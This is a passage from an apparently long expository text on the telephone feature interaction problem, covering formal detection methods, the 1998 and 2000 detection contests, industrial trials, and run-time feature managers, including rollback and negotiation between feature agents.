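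Covering arrays also leave out the order of events. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warn that the method may work less well for real-time software and other programs that depend on sequences of events. Telephone switching runs in real time and depends on such sequences. Any covering array would include a test with both Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling, but the tester would see Alice's flash connect her to Carol only if the flash came just before the Call Waiting tone. Calder and colleagues conclude that neither manual inspection nor simple testing can generally cope with so many scenarios, which is why many researchers begin with *filtering*, a first pass that discards unlikely combinations with little effort.

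## How can a conflict be detected before deployment?

A combination that survives filtering still needs a closer look, but it cannot be tested on a working switch until somebody has built the features. Many researchers therefore described what each feature does in a precise notation, then had a program compare the descriptions or explore how the features would behave together. Computer scientists call such techniques *formal methods*, and Areces and colleagues describe them as traditionally the most popular way of dealing with interactions.

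### The definition

Suppose that F1 and F2 are features, and that p1 and p2 are *properties*, meaning exact statements of what each feature must do. An engineer has checked each feature on the base service B and found that

B + F1 satisfies p1

B + F2 satisfies p2

The features interact if B + F1 + F2 fails to satisfy p1 or p2. A system satisfies a property only if the property holds for every possible sequence of events in a call, so one sequence that violates p1 or p2 is enough to prove an interaction.

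This test covers only the properties that somebody has written down, not what people want. It therefore also reports planned interactions, such as those that result from ranking the features for a busy line.

Calder and colleagues sort formal methods into three families by what the engineer writes. In the first, the engineer writes only properties, and a program checks whether they contradict each other. In the second, the engineer writes only behavior, usually as a machine that moves from state to state, and the program looks for general signs of trouble, such as a *deadlock* (a state in which nothing more can happen). In the third, the engineer writes both and applies the definition above directly, often with a *model checker*, a program that explores the states of the combined machine and tests the properties as it goes.

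### Screening and forwarding, step by step

Alice's call screening and Bob's call forwarding make a good first example. Carol's number is on Alice's screening list, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol when his line is busy. Braithwaite and Atlee (1994), in *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*, wrote a screening property that amounts to this, for every person X whom Alice might reach:

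connected(Alice, X) → cleared(X)

The arrow means "implies", and cleared(X) means that the screening feature has looked for X's number on Alice's list and not found it. The forwarding property below is a simplified version of one from Felty and Namjoshi (2003), in *Feature Specification and Automated Conflict Detection*. It applies to every caller Y:

calls(Y, Bob) and busy(Bob) → eventually forwarded(Y, Carol), unless Y hangs up first

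The example also requires one rule of the base service: when somebody answers a ringing telephone, the switch connects the caller to that person.

Alice now calls Bob, who is talking to someone else.

| Step | Event | Where the call is going | Numbers cleared | Alice's connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice dials Bob | Bob | none | none |
| 2 | Screening does not find Bob on the list | Bob | Bob | none |
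| 3 | The call reaches Bob's busy line | Bob | Bob | none |
| 4 | The switch forwards the call, and Carol's telephone rings | Carol | Bob | none |
| 5 | Carol answers | Carol | Bob | Carol |

The screening property holds through step 4 because Alice is not connected to anyone. At step 5 she is connected to Carol, whose number the screening feature has not cleared, so the property fails.

The switch's other options at step 4 don't resolve the conflict. It could give Alice a busy tone instead of forwarding the call, but if she stayed on the line, the forwarding property would fail. It could check Carol's number before ringing her, but her number is on the list, so cleared(Carol) can never be true. If it rang Carol's telephone and left the line dead when she answered, both features' properties would hold, but the switch would break the base service's rule.

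Braithwaite and Atlee's method follows a call through its states and keeps a list of what each feature has asserted or required. When a connection appears without the clearance it needs, the method reports a conflict. By then the screening feature has left the call, but its requirement is still on the list. A method that compared features only while both were active would miss the conflict.

### Contradiction without a trace

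Areces and colleagues use a program to find a similar conflict by logic alone. In their example, Carol screens out calls from Alice, and Bob forwards all his calls to Carol. The forwarding rule implies that if Alice has a dial tone and the other lines are idle, dialing Bob makes her call ring at Carol's. Under the screening rule, Alice's call never rings at Carol's. The program starts with every line idle and works out what must be true after Alice lifts the receiver and after she dials Bob. It concludes that her call both is and is not ringing at Carol's, so no system can obey all the rules.

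It is hard to define in general what counts as a contradiction. Felty and Namjoshi show this with two plainly incompatible rules. Under the first, whenever Alice calls Bob, she is eventually connected to him unless she hangs up. Under the second, whenever she calls Bob, the switch eventually forwards her to Carol unless she hangs up. Yet both rules are satisfied if Alice never calls Bob.

Felty and Namjoshi therefore required both features to be triggered again and again. The switch could still avoid a conflict by connecting Alice to Bob and then forwarding the same call, so they added a general rule that no call can be both connected and forwarded. Alice could also prevent a conflict by hanging up every time before the switch did anything, so they excluded that too. The two features conflict only under this fourth definition.

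### Conflicts found without writing a property

Call Waiting and Call Forwarding on Busy need no properties at all. It is enough to describe each as a machine that waits for an event and then acts:

- **Call Waiting:** Bob's line is busy; a call arrives; sound the tone.
- **Call Forwarding on Busy:** Bob's line is busy; a call arrives; send it to the secretary.

Combining the two machines gives a state, "Bob's line is busy", from which the same event leads to two different next steps. A program can find this by comparing the events that each feature is waiting for, without any information about what Bob expects. Stepien and Logrippo (1995), in *Feature Interaction Detection using Backward Reasoning with LOTOS*, call such an event an *ambiguous action* and treat it as a symptom of interaction. They identify the ambiguous action for these two features as the ring. (LOTOS is a language for describing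 systems whose parts run at the same time.)

Two features can use the same event without conflicting. Suppose one feature waits for a, then b, and then does c, while another waits for e, then b, and then does f. If only a has happened, b leads to c. If both a and e have happened, b could lead to either c or f. The program therefore has to explore the states the features can reach together to find out whether both can be waiting for b at the same moment.

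Braithwaite and Atlee check for two other problems as they trace a call. The first is competition for equipment. When Call Waiting takes Alice's only bridge, the program adds "uses bridge" to her list. If Three-Way Calling adds the same entry before Call Waiting has removed it, the two features conflict. The second problem is altered information. If one feature changes a piece of data, such as the caller's number, the program marks it and reports an interaction when another feature tries to use it. This check flags Calling Number Delivery together with the feature that hides a caller's number, even though that interaction is intended. Braithwaite and Atlee want such cases reported so that engineers can confirm that the intended interaction happens.

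Calder and colleagues suggest that methods based on behavior alone may be better at finding interactions nobody has predicted, because the signs of trouble are the same for all features. But some conflicts show none of these signs. In the table above, each step leads to exactly one next step and the call ends normally with two people talking, so a search for deadlocks, loops and ambiguous actions would find nothing wrong. Detecting the fault requires a written statement of what screening is supposed to guarantee.

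### Why a proof about one feature may not last

Engineers like to check a large system one part at a time and rely on each result while they check the next. In ordinary logic this is safe, because adding premises never cancels a conclusion. Anything that follows from the rules for B + F1 still follows after engineers add the rules for F2.

But telephone features are non-monotonic, so an engineer usually can't just add their rules to the existing ones. In the base service, calling a busy line produces a busy tone, but Call Forwarding on Busy sends the call elsewhere instead. If both rules are in force, they contradict each other, and a program will report a conflict between the feature and the base service even with no second feature present.

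Areces and colleagues found a contradiction when they added call screening to their model of the base service. In the model, a call to an idle line rings there, but the screening rule stopped callers on Carol's list from ringing her. They conclude that a new feature always contradicts the base service if the model of that service is complete. They removed the contradiction by replacing the original ringing rule with two new ones. A call from someone who is not on Carol's list rings as before, and a call from someone on the list gets a busy tone. Any earlier proof that used the original rule then has to be redone, because it has lost a premise.

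*Refinement* is the usual way to add detail to a description while keeping the properties already proved about it. In *On Feature Orientation and on Requirements Encapsulation Using Families of Requirements*, Bredereke (2004) argues that refinement does not suit features, because most of them both add and remove behavior. Adding behavior can invalidate a proof that something never happens, and removing behavior can invalidate a proof that something can happen. Call forwarding does both, so an engineer who adds it cannot rely on either kind of proof.

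According to Calder and colleagues, Velthuijsen was the first to explain the problem in these terms, in 1995. He suggested using non-monotonic logics, in which later information can cancel a conclusion. For example, a rule might be that a call goes to the number dialed unless a feature redirects it. Most researchers kept to ordinary logic and found special techniques to get around the difficulty.

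Calder and colleagues single out one of these, from Hall's *Feature Combination and Interaction Detection via Foreground/Background Models* (1998). Roughly, the foreground of a feature's model is the behavior the feature is meant to provide, and the background is the ordinary behavior around it. For example, Speed Calling lets a subscriber dial a number with a short code. A complete model of it might also include the busy tone that callers to a busy line hear. Call Forwarding on Busy changes that behavior, so a simple comparison would report a conflict between the two features. But the short code still works, and the busy tone was never part of Speed Calling's purpose. Hall could recognize many reported interactions as spurious by separating foreground from background, because they were clashes of this kind between one feature's foreground and another's background.

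The results of such a method depend on what the engineer classes as background. Call screening relies on the fact that dialing a number normally connects the customer to that number's line. An engineer who classed this fact as background might dismiss the conflict between screening and forwarding as spurious too.

### Too many states

A model checker has to consider every state that the combined system can reach, and the number of states grows very fast as telephones and features are added. Computer scientists call this growth *state explosion*. In the model by Areces and colleagues, a telephone without features can be in six states: idle, giving a dial tone, giving a busy tone, ringing, giving the caller a ringing tone, or engaged in a conversation. Three telephones have up to 216 combinations of states, and ten have up to about 60 million. Some combinations are impossible, such as one telephone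 engaged while all the others are idle, but features add states of their own. Braithwaite and Atlee's Call Waiting machine has six states for each of the two calls it handles.

Checking also takes more work because events can happen in different orders. Two independent features that take five steps each can interleave their steps in 252 ways. A third such feature raises that to 756,756. A program can save time by recognizing states it has already visited, but it still has to visit every distinct state.

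Researchers disagreed about how much computation it would take to detect conflicts between telephone features. Braithwaite and Atlee thought an exhaustive search was feasible because most features have few states, branch little, and must stay synchronized with the call they modify. They also traced each loop only once, because they had found no feature whose behavior depended on the number of repetitions. However, they had not yet automated their method. Areces and colleagues were more pessimistic. They showed that the running time of their method can grow exponentially with the size of the description, and in early experiments the time to check even the base service grew exponentially with the number of subscribers.

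Ideally, Felty and Namjoshi would have checked whether any program could implement both features, whatever callers did. The known methods for this were too slow to be practical, so they used an approximation with a small, fixed number of telephones, normally three. In their European review, Calder and colleagues found that only a few methods could check every state, and that many examined selected behavior. They considered two remedies very promising. One is to use symmetry. If Bob and Carol have the same features, the state where Alice is talking to Bob and Carol is idle is equivalent to the state where Alice is talking to Carol and Bob is idle, so only one needs checking. The other is to shrink the model before checking it.

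Stepien and Logrippo avoid much of the search by starting from the suspected conflict. Their method, *backward reasoning*, has three steps:

1. List the actions that appear in more than one feature.
2. Keep those where the features can run at the same time.
3. Work backward from each remaining action to see whether the system can reach a state in which both features are waiting for it.

For Three-Way Calling and Call Waiting, the shared action is the flash. In Three-Way Calling, Alice can flash only during a conversation. Before that, someone must have answered her call, and she must have dialed a number after lifting the receiver. These steps form a path back to the idle state. The program then runs the path forward to check that the rest of the network can support it, and finds that the path requires a second telephone that rings and answers.

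With that conversation in progress, the engineer starts again from the flash in Call Waiting. Alice can use it only if a third telephone is calling her. Nothing prevents that call, so both features can be waiting for the flash at once. The program never has to check what other telephones might do in the meantime, or in what order.

Stepien and Logrippo describe detection as an existence proof, in which one path that leads to a conflict is enough to show that the conflict exists. A failed search is much weaker evidence that there is no conflict, because the engineer chooses which telephones to involve and which paths to follow, and may miss the ones that would reveal a conflict.

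### Filtering, then checking by hand

Filtering reduces the number of feature combinations that need laborious checks. The joint project of the European network operators proposed a process in which engineers filter the combinations, examine the remaining ones for interactions and then look for solutions. The project left the choice of technique for each stage open.

The safest filter is a test that every interaction must meet. *Formal criteria for feature interactions in telecommunications systems* proposes such criteria, which a program can apply to mark every potentially critical spot. Engineers then analyze these spots by hand and add their decisions to the formal description. Because the criteria are necessary but not sufficient, some marked spots are harmless, but the program should not miss an interaction that fits the underlying definition. The first two steps of backward reasoning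 provide a similar filter for ambiguous actions, since two features that never run at the same time cannot be waiting for the same signal.

Other filters use rules of thumb. Bredereke tried one on a formal specification of a telephone system with nine features, counting the base service. It flagged two screening features that both removed the same section of the specification. When Bredereke read the replacements, he found that they contradicted each other, and he wrote a new rule for customers who had both features. Such a warning can be a false alarm, since two features might replace the same section with compatible rules. A rule of thumb can also discard a real conflict that looks harmless, which a filter based on a necessary condition for conflict cannot do.

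Calder and colleagues thought many researchers had come to accept that programs could direct a comprehensive analysis by hand but not replace it. Part of the reason is that somebody has to write the feature descriptions, and writing them already reveals conflicts. Stepien and Logrippo noticed that designers detected interactions "just by trying to specify them". When Areces and colleagues first wrote rules for forwarding, they realized they had unintentionally allowed only one forwarding per call. When they removed this limit, endless loops of forwarded calls became possible.

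### When the program finds nothing

Felty and Namjoshi's program at first missed a conflict that the telephone industry already knew about. Anonymous Call Rejection plays a refusal announcement to callers who withhold their numbers. Suppose Bob has both this feature and Call Forwarding on Busy, and someone withholding their number calls while his line is busy. Anonymous Call Rejection requires the switch to play the announcement, but Call Forwarding on Busy requires it to forward the call. The program found no conflict because the rules allowed the caller to hear the announcement while the switch forwarded the call.

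The rules already excluded a busy tone during forwarding, but the announcement was new and no rule covered it. After Felty and Namjoshi added rules that a call could have only one of the three outcomes, the program could detect the conflict. Every new outcome requires another such rule and a change to all the old ones, so whoever adds a feature must also maintain the shared description of the telephone system. Felty and Namjoshi therefore treat a report of "no conflict" as inconclusive. A reported conflict proves that the written properties are incompatible, but one of them may be stricter than it should be.

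The model may also differ from the switch. Braithwaite and Atlee demonstrate the ambiguous flash with a state in which Alice is using Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling together, but they note in a footnote that this state cannot occur because she has only one bridge. Stepien and Logrippo could not easily express in the language LOTOS that using one feature can disable another, so they described a simplified Call Waiting and proposed a new operator.

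Missing a real conflict is more dangerous than reporting a false one. Braithwaite and Atlee's method works on specifications, so it cannot detect race conditions or interactions that depend on how programmers implement a feature. It would probably miss the case in which Alice's Automatic Callback and Bob's Automatic Recall each find the other's line busy. Calder and colleagues describe a trade-off in how much detail to include in a model, since too little may leave out what a feature doesn't change and too much may cause the program to report conflicts that come only from the extra detail. In either case, the results apply to the model, and somebody has to relate them to the working system.

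A program that finds a conflict can usually show the sequence of events that leads to it, but not which feature should take precedence. For Anonymous Call Rejection and Call Forwarding on Busy, Felty and Namjoshi relied on the industry's documents, which give rejection precedence. They could then add a condition to the forwarding property so that it no longer applied to callers who withheld their numbers. If the documents had given forwarding precedence, a similar condition on the rejection property would have removed the conflict.

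## How well did the detection methods work?

To measure how well a method detects interactions, researchers need a list of interactions to compare its reports with. In the 1990s they had Bellcore's benchmark. From 1998 they also had sets of features that the organizers of two contests wrote for this purpose. A few telephone companies also let researchers try their methods on real products.

### The Bellcore benchmark

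By 1997, Au and Atlee had developed Braithwaite and Atlee's method into a set of programs, which they ran on the 23 interactions they counted in the benchmark. For each interaction, the programs combined the descriptions of the features and callers involved into one model, then checked every state the model could reach for signs of conflict.

| Result | Interactions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 11 | Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling need the same bridge |
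| Not yet detectable | 4 | Forwarding defeats call screening |
| Outside the method's scope | 7 | Credit-card calling and voice mail both use the # key |
| Missed | 1 | Automatic Callback and Automatic Recall each find the other line busy |

The four cases that were not yet detectable all involve violated assumptions, and Au and Atlee were still writing the program to check for these. The missed interaction was a race condition, which the programs could not detect because the feature descriptions contained no exact times.

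The seven interactions outside the method's scope mostly involved services other than plain telephone calls, such as billing and hotel telephones. Credit-card calling posed a different problem because the switch has to jump from an active call back to collecting digits when a customer presses # to make another call. In Au and Atlee's notation, a feature could force the base service to take only steps it already had, which did not include this jump.

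Excluding those seven, the programs found 11 of 16 interactions, and completing the unfinished check might have raised this to 15. But Au and Atlee doubted that describing the missing services would let them detect many of the seven, because their method could not handle data values, exact times or assumptions about the system's surroundings.

A telephone company with 800 features has a harder task because it must first find which pairs conflict, whereas the benchmark already listed the conflicting features and who must have them. Au and Atlee also don't say how many false alarms their method raised, although it reports planned interactions too.

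Features that had little to do with each other produced very large models, because their steps could occur in almost any order. The model of a group of calls had about 200 transitions between states with Three-Way Calling alone and about 1,000 with Call Waiting alone. The model had more than 5,000 transitions when one person had Three-Way Calling and another had Call Waiting.

### The detection contests

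In 1998, the fifth Feature Interaction Workshop held a contest for automated detection tools, so for the first time people other than a tool's developers judged its results. Griffeth and the other organizers limited the contest to interactions that involved two features and followed from the written requirements (*A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest*, 2000).

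Six contestants entered the feature interaction detection contest. They had from February 15 to July 15 to analyze ten features, and then until August 1 to analyze two more, according to the contest instructions, *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000). The two additions raised the number of feature pairs from 45 to 66. The second phase therefore tested whether a tool could handle new features at short notice, as telephone companies needed it to.

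They all received the same English description of each feature and the same diagrams of the events in a call, but even these had mistakes. In the archive of UofO LOTOS Research Group's *The FITS Mailing List* (1998), Griffeth sends out corrections in March and April, then corrects a feature called Return Call a week before the final deadline.

A team from Grenoble won the "Best Tool Award" with a program called Lutess. Du Bousquet, a member of the team, describes the program in *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking* (1999). Lutess tested a simulated switch with four telephones. At each step, it randomly chose an action that a user could take at that moment, such as lifting a receiver or dialing, and compared the switch's response with written properties of the features. The team tested 78 combinations of one or two features, with about a million test cases for each.

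The organizers counted a reported interaction as valid if it was on their own list of interactions they believed to exist. Lutess, the winning tool, reported 83. According to du Bousquet, about three quarters of these were valid and 14 were invalid, and Lutess missed 19 that were on the list. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since 14 invalid reports would leave 69 valid ones, or 83 percent. With either count of valid reports, Lutess found a little over three quarters of the organizers' list.

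The lists from Lutess and the organizers contained 102 different interactions in total, and agreed on only 60 to 70 percent of them. This is low, given that both lists were based on the same feature descriptions. Much of the disagreement came from the English text of those descriptions, as two of du Bousquet's examples show.

- **An invalid report.** Teen Line blocks outgoing calls at certain hours, such as homework time, unless the caller enters a code. The team inferred that the subscriber should not have to pay for any call during those hours without the code. If the subscriber also forwards incoming calls, the forwarded part of a call costs money, so Lutess reported an interaction. The organizers did not think Teen Line promised this, though a parent paying the bill might have.
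- **A missed interaction.** Hanging up normally ends a call, but a Call Waiting subscriber can hang up while another call is still on hold. Other features treat the same action as the end of the call. The team never wrote a property about how calls end, because the English descriptions took it for granted.

The number of interactions detected also depended on the composition rule. Suppose Bob forwards his calls to Carol, and both have Calling Number Delivery. When Alice calls Bob, the call rings at Carol's telephone, but Alice's number fails to appear there and appears on Bob's telephone instead. The team tried one rule that gave forwarding priority over the display and another that combined the outputs of both features. The priority rule left Bob's display blank, which removed the second fault. The team detected more interactions with the combining rule, but some of them would not occur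 on a switch that used priorities.

Random testing can't prove that there is no interaction, so du Bousquet then applied a model checker to 12 pairs of features. It ran out of memory or time on four pairs, in which Lutess had found six interactions. On the other eight, it found all six interactions that Lutess had found. The workstation had only 128 megabytes of memory, so a modern computer would probably have completed more pairs. The team also proved a property that was actually false, because its description of what users could do was too restrictive.

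The second contest, in 2000, had nearly the same format. Entrants had five months for ten features and two weeks for two more. The announcement for FIW'00, the sixth workshop, lists two scoring criteria: how many of the features a tool's language could express, and how many valid interactions the tool found. The first criterion would have exposed the gaps in Au and Atlee's coverage. Neither criterion penalizes false alarms, which matter a great deal because an engineer has to investigate each one.

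The organizers also encouraged entrants to look for three-way interactions and hoped to produce a catalog. Like their predecessors, they had to correct the feature descriptions, and they posted the corrections on the contest page for FIW'00. Kolberg, Magill and colleagues (2000) reported "several submissions" in *Results of the Second Feature Interaction Contest (Analysis)*. In their 2003 review, Calder and colleagues credit the two contests with finding unexpected interactions, but give no number. Three of the four reviewers had helped run the second contest.

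### Trials on commercial products

Calder and colleagues list 18 lines of work that applied software engineering techniques to the problem. Researchers had tested four of these at industrial scale and nine in case studies, and had reported no experiments on the other five. Two of the four industrial efforts used filtering, and the other two tried to avoid interactions through design. Calder and colleagues considered this too little evidence for strong conclusions.

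They single out one industrial use of formal methods, Holzmann and Smith's check of a large part of the call-processing software for Lucent's PathStar access server. *Automating Software Feature Verification* (2000) describes their system, FeaVer. It kept a database of feature requirements with the latest result for each, and engineers could start a new check from a web browser. When the software violated a requirement, FeaVer could show the sequence of steps in the product's own source code, so engineers could compare a reported fault directly with the working system, which most formal methods did not allow.

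But the software was fairly small. *Software Model Checking in Practice* reports that several such studies, including one of a network server checked with FeaVer (presumably PathStar), covered at most a few thousand lines. That is enough for a critical part of a switch, but checking one part can't reveal a conflict with a feature that runs elsewhere.

An industrial trial of filtering had a more puzzling result. *Formal detection of feature interactions with logic programming and LOTOS* (Gorse, Logrippo and Sincennes, 2005) describes work with the telephone manufacturer Mitel on an experimental design for internet telephony. For each of nine features, the researchers wrote down the conditions under which it acts, the event that triggers it and the results. A program then compared the features in pairs, using six rules. One rule flags two features that belong to the same subscriber and respond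 to the same event with contradictory results.

The program reported 43 suspected conflicts. The researchers had a detailed specification for six of the nine features, so they generated and ran tests for the suspected conflicts among those six. They found no real interactions. Mitel's designers knew these features well and had already prevented the conflicts.

One test involved a subscriber who forwards all calls to one number and also forwards calls to another number when the line is busy. In Mitel's specification, the first feature acted whether or not the line was busy. By Zave's definition this is still an interaction, since the second feature never behaves as described. Gorse and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether the outcome is acceptable, and suggest discouraging customers from subscribing to both features.

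So the filter's warnings were reasonable, but for these six features, Mitel's designers had already dealt with everything it flagged. A better trial would have used features that the designers did not know, or far more features. Gorse and colleagues argue that most of the hundreds of features in a real system are simple and clearly unrelated, and need no analysis. A trial with nine features can't test that claim. Mitel was still satisfied and applied for a patent.

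Gorse and colleagues also report that companies at the time usually dealt with interactions by relying on their designers' experience and skill and on very extensive testing of prototypes. After more than a decade of research on automated detection, companies were still using something close to the old paper walk-through, plus laboratory tests.

### The verdict of 2003

Calder and colleagues asked whether the field had made significant advances and gave the "pessimistic answer" that "the problem is still unresolved and we have failed thus far". Few of the methods had been tested in more than a small set of experiments, and most of those experiments used known interactions, although the goal was to find new ones. There were about four papers on formal methods for every one on methods that work during a call, but formal methods had "not yet delivered any clear advances".

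There were exceptions besides the contests. Au and Atlee mention that researchers at British Telecommunications found previously unknown interactions by running simulations and inspecting the results by hand.

The reviewers thought the pessimistic answer was only part of the truth. In their view, formal methods had greatly advanced understanding of the problem, above all by showing that adding features is non-monotonic and that any solution has to allow for this. Researchers had also developed new tools and notations, and the telephone industry had encouraged formal methods more than most industries do.

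The field deserves this credit, because engineers who know that features are non-monotonic can repeat old tests after adding one, even without a program to find the conflicts. But the field had set out to achieve something different, and the reviewers wondered whether researchers were still working on the right problem. Most of the work concerned plain telephone service, which researchers understood well and had data for, while the industry was moving to open markets and to networks that combined voice and data.

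### What companies kept to themselves

The reviewers found it very hard to judge how the research had affected industry, because competition made companies reluctant to discuss their methods. They assumed that companies had adopted some of the ideas, but offered no evidence for this.

Secrecy could bias the published record in either direction. Companies had a reason to hide effective methods from competitors, so the methods in use may have been better than the published ones. They also had a reason to hide features that had failed their customers, so the worst interactions may be missing from the public lists. If so, a tool's score on those lists is weak evidence of how it would have handled the worst interactions. Finding out would require a company's records of which interactions its engineers caught in advance and which ones customers discovered.

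Secrecy also limits where the methods can be used. Au and Atlee, the contest entrants, and Gorse and colleagues all had descriptions of every feature they analyzed. *Hybrid solutions to the feature interaction problem* assumes instead that features come from competing enterprises which "cannot or will not exchange information". Even a tool that had found every interaction in both contests would not help an engineer who had the description of only one of the two features. Calder and colleagues concluded that conflicts between different companies' services might have to be handled while the services were running.

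## Can conflicts be prevented by design or settled during a call?

Run-time methods have to resolve conflicts as well as detect them. An engineer who finds a conflict in two specifications can take a week to decide what to do about it, but a program that finds one during a call has to settle it at once because somebody is waiting on the line. Calder and colleagues see several advantages in these methods: they work on the real system instead of a model, they can cover services that a company adds later, and they don't require anyone to alter old equipment or test every scenario beforehand. Their main disadvantage is that they add processing to a system that has to respond immediately.

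### A manager with a table of pairs

Most of these methods place a program called a *feature manager* between the events in a call and the features that respond to them. When a call reaches Bob's busy line, for example, the manager decides whether Call Waiting or Call Forwarding on Busy may act. The intelligent network's standard defines only a basic manager, which prevents more than one service from being active in the same segment of a call.

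More advanced managers look up the answer in tables. In a design by Homayoon and Singh, each table describes how two features relate. The manager checks the status of one feature and then allows or forbids the other. Cain's manager passes an event only to features that its tables list as compatible. Both managers enforce decisions that engineers have already made, so they cannot handle a conflict that the engineers overlooked. Fritsche's manager can also detect conflicts, by checking whether any change violates a stored description of a feature's effect on a device. It then looks up the remedy in a matrix that engineers filled in beforehand.

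This preparation takes the most work. On a switch with 800 features, the next feature adds 800 entries to the table. If the manager needed only a description of each feature, the next feature would add only one entry. Calder and colleagues point out that new features may come from other businesses, and that the necessary information about old systems is often unavailable.

### Recording how each feature behaves alone

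Tsang and Magill (1994), in *Detecting Feature Interactions in the Intelligent Network*, propose a method that needs no information about pairs. In the form that Calder and colleagues describe, it has two stages:

1. Engineers run one feature at a time in a closed test network, and a program records how the feature behaves. The record is the feature's *signature*.
2. In the live network, the manager compares each running feature with its signature. If the two differ, the manager assumes that another feature has interfered.

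A manager could detect in this way that Bob's forwarding had bypassed Alice's call screening, if the signature includes the final connection as well as the feature's own steps.

Engineers do not have to write or read a specification to use this method, and they can even treat a whole existing telephone system as one feature and record its behavior. However, they do have to make the recordings, and the network needs a central store of signatures that grows with every feature.

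The assumption in the second stage is also questionable, because a programming error or broken equipment would look like an interaction, and so would any normal behavior that the engineers had failed to trigger during recording. Planned interactions would raise alarms too. For example, if Bob's busy-line features are ranked, the lower-ranked one stays idle in a situation where its signature shows it acting.

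### Proposing, rolling back and choosing

Marples, Magill and Smith (1995), in *An Infrastructure for Feature Interaction Resolution in a Multiple Service Environment*, borrowed an idea from transaction processing, which banks use to move money safely between accounts. A bank's computer makes the changes provisionally, then either *commits* them, making them final, or *rolls back* to the earlier state. In the telephone version, features propose responses to an event, and a feature manager accepts or rejects them.

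Marples and Magill (1998), in *The Use of Rollback to Prevent Incorrect Operation of Features*, took this further. On Bob's busy line, their method would work roughly like this:

1. Carol's call reaches Bob's line, and the manager offers this event to his features.
2. Call Waiting proposes to sound its tone, and Call Forwarding on Busy proposes to send the call to the secretary.
3. Because more than one feature has tried to handle the event, the manager assumes that they interact.
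4. It rolls the features back and works out the possible outcomes.
5. It picks the outcome with the highest precedence and commits it.

The manager needs only a ranking, with no description of the features, recordings or table of pairs. Calder and colleagues considered this the most flexible kind of run-time method but also the hardest to develop, and they knew of very few examples. Marples and Magill tried theirs in a test network called DESK, which the reviewers thought came closer to a real system than any other feature manager.

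The method detects conflicts only between features that respond to the same event, so it would miss the one between Alice's screening and Bob's forwarding. The manager would also have to hold back every feature's messages until it had chosen, because it cannot undo a ring that Carol has already heard.

In *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems*, Reiff-Marganiec (2002) calls Marples and Magill's way of resolving conflicts "essentially manual" and tries to automate it. He distinguishes *solutions*, all the ways the system could behave, from *resolutions*, the desirable ones. He uses general rules to remove undesirable behavior and duplicates, favor the behavior that satisfies the most features, apply priorities, and finally choose one of the remaining solutions. On Bob's busy line, each outcome satisfies exactly one feature, so breaking the tie would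 still require a priority.

### Negotiation between features

A ranking settles a conflict entirely in favor of one feature. Griffeth and Velthuijsen looked for compromises instead. In their method, a program called an *agent* represents each feature and pursues its goals. The agents exchange proposals and counterproposals until they find an outcome acceptable to all of them.

Suppose Alice has an unlisted number and calls Bob, who has Calling Number Delivery. Bob's agent asks for her number. Alice's agent refuses but offers her name. If Bob only wants to know who is calling, his agent can accept, and both people get what they need.

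The agents could negotiate directly or through a negotiator that suggests solutions from past experience. Alternatively, an arbitrator could take over the agents' instructions and decide alone. Griffeth and Velthuijsen focused on the version with a negotiator and built it on an experimental platform called Touring Machine, but published no conclusive report of how well it worked. Buhr and colleagues had features communicate through a *blackboard*, a shared store of data that every agent can read and change. Mitel used this technique in its product MediaPath. Amer and colleagues added scores from 0 to 100 for how desirable an outcome is to each agent. The scores change as the call progresses, and the highest one wins.

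Agents can negotiate only if someone has worked out beforehand which goals conflict. They also have to communicate, which was very difficult in the telephone network of the time, so a company often had to change the network. Negotiations also often need a hierarchy to guide them, which brings back some of the ranking that negotiation was supposed to replace.

Many run-time methods settle conflicts more simply, by ending the call. Calder and colleagues partly defend this, arguing that ending a single call will at most annoy the people on it, while a sophisticated resolution takes computing time and may confuse them anyway. This argument is reasonable for most calls, but not for a call to an emergency operator.

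### When the features come from rival companies

For a company that has written all its own features, run-time methods are one of several options. Deregulation threatened to leave only run-time methods. In *The network operator's perspective*, Tsang and Magill (1998) expected regulators in many countries to make the established operators open their networks to other service providers. They point out in *Learning to detect and avoid run-time feature interactions in intelligent networks* (1998) that no single organization would then be likely to see every specification.

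Calder and colleagues expected companies to add services so continuously that nobody could keep a complete list of them. They therefore agree with an earlier analysis by Kolberg and Kimbler, which found that most known methods can handle conflicts between one provider's own services, but that the only options for conflicts between providers are run-time methods that need no detailed knowledge of the services.

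By this standard, an operator's options for a rival's feature look roughly like this:

| Method | What somebody must supply beforehand | Can it include a rival's feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Table of pairs | A decision about every pair | Only if the rival explains how the feature works |
| Recorded behavior | A recording of each feature alone | Only if the operator can first run it in a test network |
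| Rollback | A ranking or general rules | Yes, if the feature's responses pass through the manager |
| Negotiation | Knowledge of which goals conflict | Only if the feature has a compatible agent |

The methods that need the least information are the worst at choosing an outcome. Calder and colleagues found that methods with advance knowledge of the features resolved conflicts best. They hoped for hybrids in which engineers work out general rules at design time and a manager applies them during calls, but little had been published on this approach.

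Companies hardly used run-time methods. The reviewers knew of only two apparent industrial implementations, Touring Machine and MediaPath, and noted that conference papers on the subject were becoming rarer. They suggested that engineers may have been able to handle the conflicts at design time so far, and that the necessary network changes may have cost too much.

### Precedence in a commercial switch

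Cisco's *System Description* of its BTS 10200 Softswitch (2007), a product manual, has a chapter on feature interactions that shows how a manufacturer could deal with conflicts at design time. A *softswitch* is a telephone switch that consists mainly of software and can handle calls over data networks.

Every call passes through a fixed series of checkpoints, which Cisco calls trigger detection points. A call reaches one when the switch has collected the dialed digits, for example, and another when the switch finds the line busy. Each feature acts at certain checkpoints, and the feature whose checkpoint comes first goes first. If two features act at the same checkpoint, the switch follows a precedence table. Cisco built this table into the system according to an industry specification, and the telephone company cannot change it.

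At the checkpoint for a busy line, Call Waiting takes precedence over Call Forwarding on Busy. If Bob is talking to Alice when Carol calls, he hears the Call Waiting tone. If someone else calls while Carol is waiting, Call Forwarding sends that call to his secretary. It also forwards calls when Call Waiting cannot work, such as when Bob is still dialing. Bob therefore gets some use from both features he pays for, although Carol still won't reach the secretary if he ignores the tone. Cisco advises telephone companies to be able to tell subscribers which feature takes precedence.

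A second table lists *inhibitions*, in which one feature prevents others from acting later in the call. A call to 911 turns off Call Waiting and makes the switch ignore the flash. Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling turn each other off, which settles what a flash means in most situations. Busy line verification turns off 22 other entries in the table while it is in use.

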